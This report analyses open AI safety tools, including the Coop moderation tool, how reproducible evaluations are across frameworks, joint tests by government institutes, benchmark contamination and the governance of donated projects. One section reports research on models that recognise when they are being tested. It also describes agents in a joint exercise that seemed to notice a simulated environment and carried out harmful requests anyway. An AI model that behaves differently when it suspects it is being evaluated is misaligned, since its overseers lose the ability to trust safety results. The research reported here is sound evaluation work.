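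The way ROOST acquired Coop is a point in its favour. Coop was originally Cove, a start-up's commercial product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors, and spent months rebuilding it so that platforms could run it on their own computers. Without the purchase, the owner might have sold the code to another company or abandoned it. Because donors funded it, the release didn't depend on the commercial motives that Lerner and Tirole describe.

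Coop's detectors are less independent of vendors than its code. Coop can connect to detection services from Google and OpenAI, both founding partners. In November 2026, OpenAI released a Coop-compatible classifier for finding new images of child abuse. The classifier is free, but only for organisations that apply and get approval, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI requires applicants to be able to review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC, which is a sensible condition for this material. Still, a platform that relies on the classifier needs OpenAI's continued permission, whatever Coop's licence allows.

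ROOST says that with Coop, all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays within Kyodo's systems. But ROOST's diagram of the installation shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's moderation service, which has to receive a message to check it. Kyodo controls where Coop stores its cases and could switch off the OpenAI service, but it would then need another detector or more reports from its users.

### Shared software, separate policies

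ROOST says it shares only software, in response to the worry that shared moderation tools will leave one organisation deciding what people may say on hundreds of platforms. Coop's project page states, "The platform owns its policy." Khan likewise notes that ROOST offers no universal moderation guidelines, and that each platform has to write and maintain its own. Bluesky, for example, chose the countries for its T-shirt rule, using the rule engine ROOST provided.

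This arrangement also makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. A user mislabeled by the T-shirt rule can complain to Bluesky, which wrote the rule. The platform also decides whether to act on complaints, and an administrator can turn off the appeals setting in Coop.

The separation is weakest in the detectors. The company that trains a classifier to score images for nudity has already chosen how it treats a photo of a mastectomy scar. A support group for cancer patients could raise the score at which Coop acts, or send every such image to a person, but it couldn't change what the classifier had learned to count as nudity. Platforms that use the same classifier will share its mistakes, even though each has its own written policy.

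Small platforms may also lack the time or knowledge to write good rules. Khan worries that smaller developers won't be able to adapt the tools, and suggests that ROOST offer training, grants or technical help. ROOST has shown with Kyodo that it can help one enthusiastic user. If there were hundreds, they would probably rely more on example rules and default settings than on direct help, and whoever wrote those rules and settings would influence policy on every platform that left them unchanged.

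Khan also worried that the absence of Meta, Reddit and Snap at the launch could prevent common standards from forming. Coop now connects to Meta's open source system for recognising known abusive images, so a company can help the project without joining it. Khan's article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which disclosed that it and ROOST both receive money from the Knight Foundation.

### Adoption without measured effects

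None of ROOST's accounts of these deployments measures whether users became safer. Bluesky could find out by taking random samples of the posts people saw before and after a new rule, and having reviewers count the harmful ones without knowing which period each post came from. If 50 of 10,000 posts were harmful before the rule and 30 of 10,000 after, the rule might have helped. Bluesky would also need to check how many innocent accounts the rule had caught. And because spammers sometimes leave for unrelated reasons, it would need to compare the result with a similar kind of abuse that the rule didn't cover.

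Official recognition does not replace such a study. On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its register of open technology for governments and aid agencies. It reviewed Coop against nine criteria, including licensing, clear ownership, documentation, privacy and whether the design avoids harm. A program could meet all nine and still send reviewers the wrong cases.

Inspect's effect on safety is equally hard to isolate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and AISI uses Inspect for many of its evaluations. If developers fixed those vulnerabilities, the public probably benefited. But AISI also had skilled staff and early access to the models, and might have found the same vulnerabilities with a different framework. Apollo's decision to switch is good evidence for the more modest claim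 that Inspect saves evaluators work.

On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The researchers plan to identify gaps in the tools' performance and publish a guide to testing them. Platforms such as Kyodo, which already act on what these tools flag, could use the results to estimate how much abuse they miss and how often they open an innocent user's photos.

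## Tests of whether shared tools give reliable results

If a shared framework makes safety scores comparable, two teams that test the same model on the same questions should get nearly the same result. Governments have checked this through the network that saw AISI's Playbook in Seoul. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The AI Security Institute lists nine countries and the European Union as the network's members. Groups of members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn about testing methods.

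### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used the evaluation platforms Inspect and Moonshot, the latter from Singapore. One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. Another, SQuAD 2.0, contains questions about short texts, including some that can't be answered from the text, to check whether the model invents an answer. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores.

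| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on reply length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they resolved both differences, the American and Singaporean scores were 0.2 points apart. The British score stayed slightly lower, perhaps because the British team used different examples; only the other two teams are known to have used the same eight.

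The gap on SQuAD 2.0 arose instead because the teams had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British team gave basic instructions and no examples. Their scores differed by 9.4 points without any bug, because the British team had measured how the model responds to a basic prompt and the American team how well it can do with a refined one.

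Evaluators must make such a choice themselves, though a framework can record it. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to mark every model's answers the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts according to what they want to learn. A model's results on a prompt that suits it badly reveal little about what it could do. Two institutes could both follow this advice and use Inspect, yet publish scores nine points apart.

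### Agents, judges and nine languages

The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, on AI agents, which the same nine participants ran. The United States is on neither list.

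In one half of the third exercise, two unnamed models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. Singapore ran all the main tests on Moonshot, so the framework and the agents' tools stayed the same apart from translation. Two other models then judged the results, as did people who knew each language.

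The judges were the test's main weakness. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Errors of this size could easily hide a real difference between two languages or create a false one. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

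Even a correctly marked score could mislead. One agent's pass rate on the private-information tasks was about eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, doubted that the agent was more careful in Farsi. It often failed to operate the translated tools, so it couldn't finish the harmful actions it had started. The team expects such agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

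The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The UK, the EU and Australia agreed on a baseline set-up for two open models and two public sets of puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no statistically significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Only temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, clearly affected one of the models. Seah and colleagues call that model E in their analysis but F in their key findings, an error readers can resolve from the charts.

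Chance affected the results more than most of the settings did. Each agent attempted every puzzle ten times. On Intercode, the easier set, one agent got mixed results on 45 of the 79 puzzles, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. The other agent got mixed results on 39. Two teams using identical software and running each puzzle once could therefore get noticeably different lists of solved puzzles. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs would have been a sensible minimum here.

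### One benchmark in two frameworks

Frameworks were already giving different results in 2023. That year, Hugging Face compared three implementations of MMLU, a general knowledge test, after its public leaderboard showed unexpected scores. The model LLaMA 65B scored about 64% in two of them and 49% in the third.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*. They ran tests of image understanding through two open source frameworks, lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit, first with each framework's own instructions to the model and then with one common instruction. The table shows the resulting scores for one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

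| Test | lmms-eval, own instructions | VLMEvalKit, own instructions | lmms-eval, common instruction | VLMEvalKit, common instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| MMStar | 62.7 | 62.1 | 47.9 | 61.1 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| OCRBench | 80.5 | 25.2 | 83.2 | 25.2 |

With their own instructions, the frameworks agreed to within a point on three of these four tests and were 55 points apart on the fourth. Agreement got worse when they used the common instruction. On POPE, the model's score in lmms-eval fell from 88.4 to zero, although the model could evidently still do the task. Each framework's scoring code is written for answers in the form that its own instructions specify, such as a single word. If a foundation standardised the prompts but not the scoring code, it could make results less comparable.

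Lee and colleagues propose a small "verifier" model that checks whether an answer has the right meaning, whatever its form. With the verifier, the POPE answers that had scored zero scored 87.1, and all four OCRBench results fell between 84.8 and 86.0. But it didn't close the gap on MMStar, and it was wrong about 15% of the time on a human-checked sample. Lee and colleagues are also presenting their own product. If everyone adopted the verifier, their scores would agree more closely but would also share its errors.

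Tests of cybersecurity knowledge have similar problems. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of them with ten models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one test because the test limited replies to five tokens, while the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the scoring code counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With the limit raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

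Another model, Gemma-4, scored 100% on a task because the scoring code left out unreadable answers. Only two of its 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct. If the other 998 had counted as wrong, the score would have been 0.2%. Under common settings, the model scored 70.9%.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight tests through one harness with common settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one test. They don't present their harness as the correct one, because commonly used scoring methods can rank models differently. On a multiple-choice test, a harness can either read the answer a model writes or calculate which option the model gives the highest probability. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by the first method and 86.6% by the second, whereas Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%.

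This matters for governance because someone must choose the default method. If Google, which makes Gemma, had a seat on the committee, its engineers could argue for the second method in good faith and on technical grounds, and their rivals would have equally respectable reasons to prefer the first. A project can make the choice less important by reporting both scores, though this makes the leaderboard less tidy.

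Detailed records help people find such problems. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, reran three models on 14 tests and compared each answer with the official record. In one test, the same published recipe had selected different questions. In another, the official record contained empty replies that had scored zero, but the rerun produced real ones. Average scores alone wouldn't have revealed either problem. Berriche and colleagues found that the documentation for their eight tests didn't give enough information to reproduce 44 of 72 settings.

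### The software around an agent

Differences can be larger for agents, because the choice of harness also affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI changed only the harness on a related test and found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These differences are larger than the improvements of two to four points that papers often present as progress.

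A standard harness makes it easier to compare models, but its results may not predict how a model will perform for customers, who will use it inside a product with its own harness. A bank choosing a coding agent should test the whole product. A regulator comparing the models themselves needs the standard harness, and perhaps a second one to check that the ranking stays the same.

CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* (2026) describes an even larger effect in a search for software security flaws. With a generic approach, nearly 80% of the flaws the AI models reported were false alarms. The figure was about 20% with the company's specialised harness, which concentrates on code an attacker could reach and then checks each finding.

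This is a vendor's test of its own product. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of findings behind either percentage, and says only that it used the same "class" of models in both cases. It says that discovery remained "exceptional" but doesn't report how many real flaws the stricter process threw away, which a buyer would want to know. If the generic approach produced 1,000 reports, 200 of them real, and the stricter process kept 150, 120 of them real, false alarms would fall from 80% to 20% of reports, but 80 real flaws would be lost.

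The result also gives little support to open tools in particular, because the better harness was CrowdStrike's proprietary one. The result may well show that careful engineering around a model helps, but an open harness would have to achieve the same reduction before anyone could credit openness.

### When everyone has the same error

Agreement between testers is weaker evidence that a result is reliable if they all run the same code. In the 2024 exercise, the institutes noticed the problem on GSM8K because Singapore's score stood out. If all three had used Singapore's first version, they would probably have agreed on about 90%, and nobody would have had reason to look for the missing six points. A common framework removes many accidental differences, including some that would expose faults.

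*Position* (2026) describes a harness for comparing research agents in which two components interpreted a result differently, so the software recorded every failed script as a success. A fault like this in a private project misleads one team, but in a widely used safety framework it could make many unsafe agents look safe, and every organisation that repeated the test would get the same wrong result.

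Shared test questions carry the same risk. One Intercode puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. A search of the logs also found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could sometimes work around the trouble, so these figures don't show how many attempts it ruined. Still, faults in the tests may have made the models seem worse at hacking than they are, which is a worrying error when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities.

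Answer keys can also contain errors. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among models to pick out suspicious questions. An automated check of 998 of them against outside sources confirmed that 238 had the wrong official answer. These were the most doubtful questions, so the result is not an error rate for the tests as a whole, but anyone using the same questions would have the same mistakes in their answer key.

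Whether a second tool is worth adding depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first. None of these experiments measured that overlap. The two judges in the joint exercise were both usually more lenient than people, which suggests that they miss some of the same faults. But on the private-information tasks in Farsi, one judge erred mostly by being too lenient and the other mostly by being too strict, so a second judge would probably have caught some of the first one's errors. The institutes already have the data to measure the overlap, because people marked the tasks that both judges had marked.

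### What happens to public questions

Even a test with perfect software can lose its value once models have learned the answers. The clearest way to measure this is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models hardly dropped. Exposure to the original questions inflated some scores much more than others, which distorts a ranking more than raising all scores equally would.

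Tests of programming show a similar pattern. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues gave models a written description of a software bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the code. The highest accuracy was 76% for bugs from a popular public test and 53% for bugs from projects outside it. This gap is a reason to distrust small differences in scores on that test, but it doesn't prove memorisation, because the test's projects may have clearer file names.

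Models may also detect that they are being tested. This is a greater problem for safety tests than for maths tests, because a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test will score as safer than it is. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test transcript as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

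In the third joint exercise, markers found at least two English transcripts from one agent and five from the other in which the agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. Sometimes it carried out a harmful request and then warned against doing so in the real world. These transcripts are a small share of 156 tasks, but they include only cases where the agent wrote something revealing. NAAIMES warns that a model may be suspicious without saying so, and asks evaluators to report any suspicion it expresses.

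More realistic tests should make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Some of the simulated tools in the joint exercise didn't accept commands that the real services would, which may have revealed the simulation. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a later exercise with one partner, in which the two teams designed more lifelike tasks and tools. Keeping questions secret does little to stop models from recognizing a test, because a model can tell that a question is artificial even if it has never seen it before.

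### AILuminate's hidden prompts

Secrecy does protect against memorised answers, and AILuminate is the best-known safety test that relies on it. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium whose members include chipmakers, AI companies and universities, and whose early safety test used Llama Guard to mark answers. MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024, with 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. Half are practice prompts, of which MLCommons published 1,200. It keeps the other half hidden and bases the official grade on them.

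Several AI models together decide whether each reply breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons then compares the system's share of violations with that of a reference system. If the reference broke the rules in 2% of its replies, a system would be graded "very good" below 1%, "good" from 1% to 3%, "fair" from 3% to 6%, and "poor" above 6%. An "excellent" grade requires a share below 0.1%, whatever the reference does. Broad grades suit the evidence on reliability better than exact percentages would, although a small scoring error can still move a system across a boundary.

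A developer can practise on the open prompts and learn what kind of reply scores well on AILuminate. If its model has merely memorised them, the model should do worse on the hidden half, and the gap would be a useful warning. But to test a closed model through its maker's online service, MLCommons has to send the hidden prompts to that maker, so the protection depends on the company keeping a promise not to store or train on them.

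MLCommons also has a conflict of interest, because Google, Microsoft and Meta are members and its first published grades covered models from all three. Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 were graded "very good", while Meta's largest Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o were "good". OLMo, from the non-profit AI2, was "poor", but that isn't clear evidence of favouritism, since OLMo was a research model that AI2 hadn't prepared for public use as companies prepare theirs. The grades are what one would expect from honest marking, but they would look much the same if members had quietly avoided categories in which all their models were weak.

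Outsiders can't settle the question because the evidence they would need is in the hidden half of AILuminate's prompts. Anyone could open the Intercode puzzle and see that the file name was wrong. A similar mistake in a hidden prompt would remain until someone inside MLCommons found it. Developers whose systems got bad grades are best placed to complain, but they can't see the prompts either.

MLCommons could recover some of that scrutiny while keeping its current prompts hidden. An independent auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, draw a random sample of hidden prompts and replies, and have people mark them without knowing which company made each model. The auditor could publish how often the official marking was wrong, separately for members and non-members. If it wrongly failed 2% of members' safe replies and 5% of non-members', the gap would be a serious problem even if nobody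 intended it. MLCommons could also publish hidden prompts whenever it replaces them, so that outsiders could check past grades.

No experiment so far has compared tools under different kinds of control. The institutes changed prompts, temperature and languages, and other researchers changed frameworks and scoring rules. A neutral board can approve a flawed scoring rule, such as one that gives a perfect score based on two readable answers, even if a single company maintains an accurate one. A fair comparison would follow the same project before and after a change in who controls it.

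## Studies of projects whose control changed hands

PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Meta handed to a foundation in September 2022, allows that kind of comparison. Its code was open source before and after the move, and only control over its future changed. Neither PyTorch nor most of the other projects that researchers have followed through a change of control are safety tools, so their histories are only a rough guide to what would happen to Inspect or asago.

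### PyTorch before and after

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, distinguish access rights from control rights. Access rights let a company use a technology now and profit from it, while control rights let someone decide later what happens to it, such as whether it will keep supporting a particular chip. Meta's donation changed only the control rights.

They expected outside chip makers to contribute more once Meta couldn't decide alone, and outside companies that build apps with PyTorch to hardly react. Chip makers have more to fear from hold-up because they write code that makes PyTorch run well on their own processors, and they lose that investment if the project later drops support for them. App builders depend only on the commands that all users share, which no owner is likely to change much.

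Yue and Nagle collected the changes that 4,138 people made to PyTorch's public code between April 2020 and September 2023. They worked out each person's employer from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active people by hand. Their main measure is whether a person changed the code at least once in a given month. They treat April to September 2022 as a transition period, because Meta had agreed the move in principle that spring and had told a few companies. Their published coefficients imply these monthly averages:

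| Contributors | People | Active before | Active in transition | Active after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' staff became about twice as likely to contribute in a given month, while people at app builders and cloud providers became slightly less likely. Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47%, but their formula divides the change by the later level instead of the earlier one. The increase is modest in absolute numbers, from about 26 active chip-company contributors in a typical month before the transition to about 53 after it, compared with about 170 from Meta. The increase for outside companies as a whole after the announcement isn't statistically significant.

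Meta's activity rose during the transition and then fell back to roughly where it had started. Yue and Nagle describe a small decrease over the whole period, but it is statistically significant only if they leave out the earliest data. The fall from the peak is clearer. Many experienced Meta contributors made their last change just before the announcement, and the project as a whole grew only slightly. Yue and Nagle argue that Meta's decline is a consequence of shared control, since a company that can no longer steer a project has less reason to pay for it.

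Yue and Nagle divided PyTorch's code into 158 areas and compared six months before the transition with six months after it. Outside companies tended to do less in the areas where Meta did less, which counts against the explanation that they simply took over work Meta was dropping. The same result should concern anyone who receives a donated tool. If Anthropic's engineers stopped working on Petri's scoring rubric, for example, PyTorch's history gives no reason to expect that other companies would take over the work.

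### Was the change of control the cause?

Only one project, PyTorch, changed hands, and the change affected all its contributors at once, so no unaffected PyTorch contributors can serve as a control group. ChatGPT also came out about two months after the announcement and raised demand for AI chips. Meta chose the timing, perhaps because it already planned to spend less, so Yue and Nagle don't claim to know what caused the changes in Meta's own activity.

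If general excitement about AI had led chip makers to contribute more to PyTorch, app builders and cloud providers should have contributed more too, but they didn't. Chip makers should also have contributed more to TensorFlow, a competing library that stayed under Google's control. Relative to other companies, chip makers gained about 11.6 percentage points on PyTorch and 1.8 on TensorFlow, a difference of 9.8 points that a general AI boom can't easily explain. The groups also show no sign of diverging before the transition.

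The timing is harder to explain, because most of the chip makers' increase came between April and September 2022, before the public knew of the move. Yue and Nagle suggest that some companies had advance notice, but they have no list of them. They also find that chip makers without a seat on the first board drove the later rise, and these companies seem less likely to have known in advance. A few product launches that spring could have produced a similar jump.

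TensorFlow may also be a poor comparison because outside companies were already leaving it. A chip maker that expected PyTorch to win would have put more engineers on it whoever controlled it. Yue and Nagle reply that very few people moved from one project to the other, but a company can shift its effort by hiring new people. The study makes it likely that shared control attracted some chip makers, but it doesn't show how many of the extra 27 people a month came for that reason.

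Meta gave up only part of its control over PyTorch. The foundation's board took over business decisions and broad strategy, but the same maintainers went on running the code. In July 2024, PyTorch's public code was still technically a copy of a version inside Meta, so only current Meta employees could complete a change to it. Companies were therefore responding to a change in the governing board but not in the maintainers, and a safety project that replaced both might see a larger effect.

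Board seats had no visible effect on contributions. Microsoft and Amazon joined the first board but didn't contribute more. NVIDIA also joined, and its activity fell, perhaps because its chips were already so popular that any owner of PyTorch would have to support them. A company that pays for a seat on a safety project's board may likewise gain a vote without assigning engineers to the project.

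Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub. Neither had a role in the analysis, and a foundation would be unlikely to choose the finding that the project barely grew.

For a safety tool, the closest equivalent of a chip maker is a company whose product has to connect to it. For Inspect, that could be a company selling AI models or sandboxes, and for a guardrail, it could be the maker of a detector. The PyTorch result suggests that these companies would send more engineers to a neutral project. Evaluators such as METR, which mainly use the tool, would probably behave as before. The extra engineers would help the tool work with more products, but more of its contributors would then be employed by companies that make the systems under test. The PyTorch data, like other counts of contributions, can't show whether such contributors weaken tests.

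### What donors want

Osborne studied 43 donations, including Meta's, of AI software to two bodies within the Linux Foundation. Osborne read the donors' pitches and later announcements, received questionnaire replies about 16 of the projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

The resulting taxonomy separates employees' motives from their companies' and divides both into social, economic and technological motives. A developer may want recognition, a better job, or permission to use a chat program that the employer blocks. The company may want a good reputation, outside labour or influence over industry standards. The two sets of motives are often hard to separate, because the developer who gains a reputation is also the one who persuades the managers. Developers drove the decision in six of the 16 cases and managers in seven.

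All 16 respondents wanted to attract new contributors. Thirteen called the move to open governance important, and ten wanted to influence industry standards. Osborne concludes that companies give up control mainly to achieve other goals. A maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that began at Uber, explained that companies prefer not to help a project that a possible competitor started. The company that started the project has to overcome this fear, which Yue and Nagle also describe.

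Donating a project often achieved less than the donors had hoped. A maintainer of another project, Elyra, said that donated projects "are still driven by the main inventors". Kedro's maintainers, who worked for a consultancy, had turned down outside contributions because the quality was too low, and Ludwig's maintainer said that training newcomers requires the company to spend time and money. Meta gained new contributors only from companies with a particular reason to contribute.

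Donating a project can also be a way to keep it alive. Ludwig's maintainer was leaving the company after a reorganisation and gave the project away so that it would survive. Kedro's clients had asked what would happen to the software if the team disappeared. Lerner and Tirole's suspicion that companies give away what they can't sell doesn't fit PyTorch, which was already the most popular library of its kind, but it may fit some of the smaller projects. A prospective user trying to judge whether a donor is investing in a tool or leaving it would learn more from how many engineers the donor has promised, and for how long, than from a press release about "democratising AI".

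People reported the motives they were willing to state, often after the event. No PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire, and the sample includes no company that considered a donation and decided against it. Osborne worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, which probably made maintainers more willing to talk and may have made them more polite.

### Rivals in the same project

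*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes cooperation on projects that one company still controlled. The researchers examined TensorFlow, PyTorch before its donation, and Transformers, a library that Hugging Face controls. In each project, the host company's own staff made roughly 80% of the changes. The researchers also invited 350 developers from outside companies to be interviewed, and interviewed ten.

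Much of the important work happened in private. A developer at a graphics chip maker described regular closed meetings with Meta's PyTorch team, where the two companies discussed unreleased products and agreed on priorities. When a bug in AMD's code slowed the developer's team, the team pressed Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's own part of the code. Developers without access to such meetings struggled to contribute to discussions that referred to confidential hardware.

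Similar meetings would be useful to a safety project, within limits. A model developer may need to tell the maintainers of an evaluation framework about an unreleased model so that the framework supports it on release day, but the developer shouldn't learn which questions the next test will contain. A foundation could allow conversations about supporting new models, forbid conversations about test questions, and publish a list of who met whom. Moving the project to a neutral host would not automatically put these rules in place, because companies would still have secrets to protect.

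The interviews also reveal a problem with the contribution counts. Yue and Nagle classify the consultancy Quansight as an outside app developer, but Meta was paying it to work on PyTorch. Quansight's 22 people are too few to change the study's main result much, though they made 3,703 changes, more than any other outside company except NVIDIA. Counting contributors' employers can therefore overstate a safety tool's independence if the count ignores who pays those employers.

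One developer described how Hugging Face, which hosted a program for running language models, moved it from the Apache 2.0 licence to a more restrictive one without consulting contributors. A handful of companies, including the developer's own start-up, forked the program, and the start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects altogether. This is a single account from one side, but it shows how a dispute over control of one project can lose a host the goodwill it needs for others. Another developer thought the risk of a host using its control this way was generally higher with start-ups than with large companies, because start-ups are under more pressure to earn money from the software itself.

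### Rules that grow by addition

Some projects change hands more gradually, as a founder lets the community share decisions. Debian, a free operating system, took several years in the 1990s to replace its founder's authority with annual elections. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in the public governance files of 637 GitHub projects. The researchers used software to identify who each rule applied to, what it covered, and whether it allowed or required something, then compared the first version of each file with the latest.

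On average, the number of kinds of role in the files rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and the number of kinds of action from 3.9 to 4.5. Adjusting for the greater length of later files removes about half of the increase in roles and more than half of the increase in actions. Mentions of oversight bodies grew from 1.6% to 2.7% of all mentions of roles. The balance between different kinds of action, such as giving approval or sharing information, hardly changed. Projects seem to add committees and duties but rarely rewrite their original arrangements, so the first governance file that asago publishes may matter for a long time.

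Only 279 of these 637 projects had versions of the file from different days. The others edited it only on the day they created it. A new file may also describe arrangements that already existed. The researchers studied what projects wrote, and a founder can keep making every decision even when the written rules are good.

Their most useful finding for safety tools may be that statements about what people can do outnumbered statements about what they can't by about 40 to 1. That suits a project that depends on volunteers, but a safety test also needs a few firm prohibitions, for example that nobody may approve a change to the scoring of their own employer's model. A project that copied its governance file from typical infrastructure software would probably lack that rule.

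### Whether a fork protects users

Control can also move the other way, when a company that has accepted years of outside contributions tightens its licence. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) follows three projects in which this led to a fork. HashiCorp owns Terraform, one of the programs for which asago would write settings. Redis, a database, and Elasticsearch, a search engine, each belong to a company with a similar name. All three companies objected to competitors selling services based on their code. Foster counted who contributed to each project and its fork.

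| | Terraform and OpenTofu | Redis and Valkey | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence change | August 2023 | March 2024 | February 2021 |
| Time until the fork | 15 days | 8 days | 68 days |
| Regular outside contributors to the original, before | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| The same, after | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First host of the fork | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation | Amazon |
| Main contributors to the fork | 31 people, 11 organisations | 29 people, 10 companies | 7 people at Amazon, 2 elsewhere |

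"Regular" means at least five code changes for Terraform and Redis and at least ten for Elasticsearch. Each period is a year long, except that Foster had only six months of data for Redis after the change and for Valkey.

Valkey, a fork of Redis, is the best example in support of the right to fork. Outside contributors made more than half of the changes to Redis in the year before its licence changed. All the regular outside contributors then stopped working on Redis, and 18 people who had worked on it went on to work on Valkey. Users who switched to Valkey therefore got software from people who already knew the code.

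Terraform is a harder test, because HashiCorp's staff had written almost all of it. The two regular outside contributors made 13 changes in a year, compared with 971 by HashiCorp's regular contributors. More than 100 companies supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, and when it didn't, some of them started OpenTofu. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before, but they kept an open version going, which is better than sceptics of forking might have expected.

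But a few companies soon did most of the work. Spacelift wrote 55% of the lines added to OpenTofu in its first year, and three companies together wrote about 80%. OpenTofu's 11 main organisations made 540 changes, while HashiCorp's regular contributors made 1,620 to Terraform. A count of changes is a crude measure of progress, and a fork may not need to match the original. The foundation's ownership would protect OpenTofu's users from another change of licence, but if Spacelift left, they could find themselves looking for maintainers again.

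Foster finds that the two forks that began at a foundation had a wider range of contributors than Amazon's OpenSearch. The foundation may not fully explain the difference, because Valkey inherited a varied group of contributors from Redis, and many companies had a stake in Terraform. OpenSearch also became less dependent on Amazon before it moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. Regular contributors from Amazon wrote 80% of its added lines in the first year and 63% in the last year before the move.

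These forks are also the ones that succeeded. Foster counted about 18 projects whose vendors had dropped open source licences since 2018, and found lasting forks of only five. Users of the others may not have needed a fork, or nobody may have been willing to pay for one. The contribution data also don't show how many users moved to the forks, what the move cost them, or how quickly each fork repaired security faults. These figures determine how much a fork reduces a firm's loss in the earlier calculation about a change of terms.

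Some owners later offered open source licences again. According to *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), Elastic added an open source licence in August 2024, InfluxDB returned to open source licences in January 2025, and Redis added one in May 2025. A company that left Redis as soon as its licence changed could have had an open source version again 14 months later, though it couldn't have known that. Foster cites an analyst who found no sign that the stricter licences had improved vendors' finances. If other owners notice this, fewer may switch to stricter licences.

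*Why Memory Components Fail* attributes the stability of PostgreSQL, a database that has kept its licence since the 1990s, to the thousands of contributors who each own the copyright in their own work. That can't be the whole explanation, because a permissive licence such as MIT already lets a company sell later versions on closed terms, even if it doesn't own the copyright in all the code. PostgreSQL's users are also protected because no company runs the official project, so a closed version would be one product among several. Inspect has similar protection because a government hosts it.

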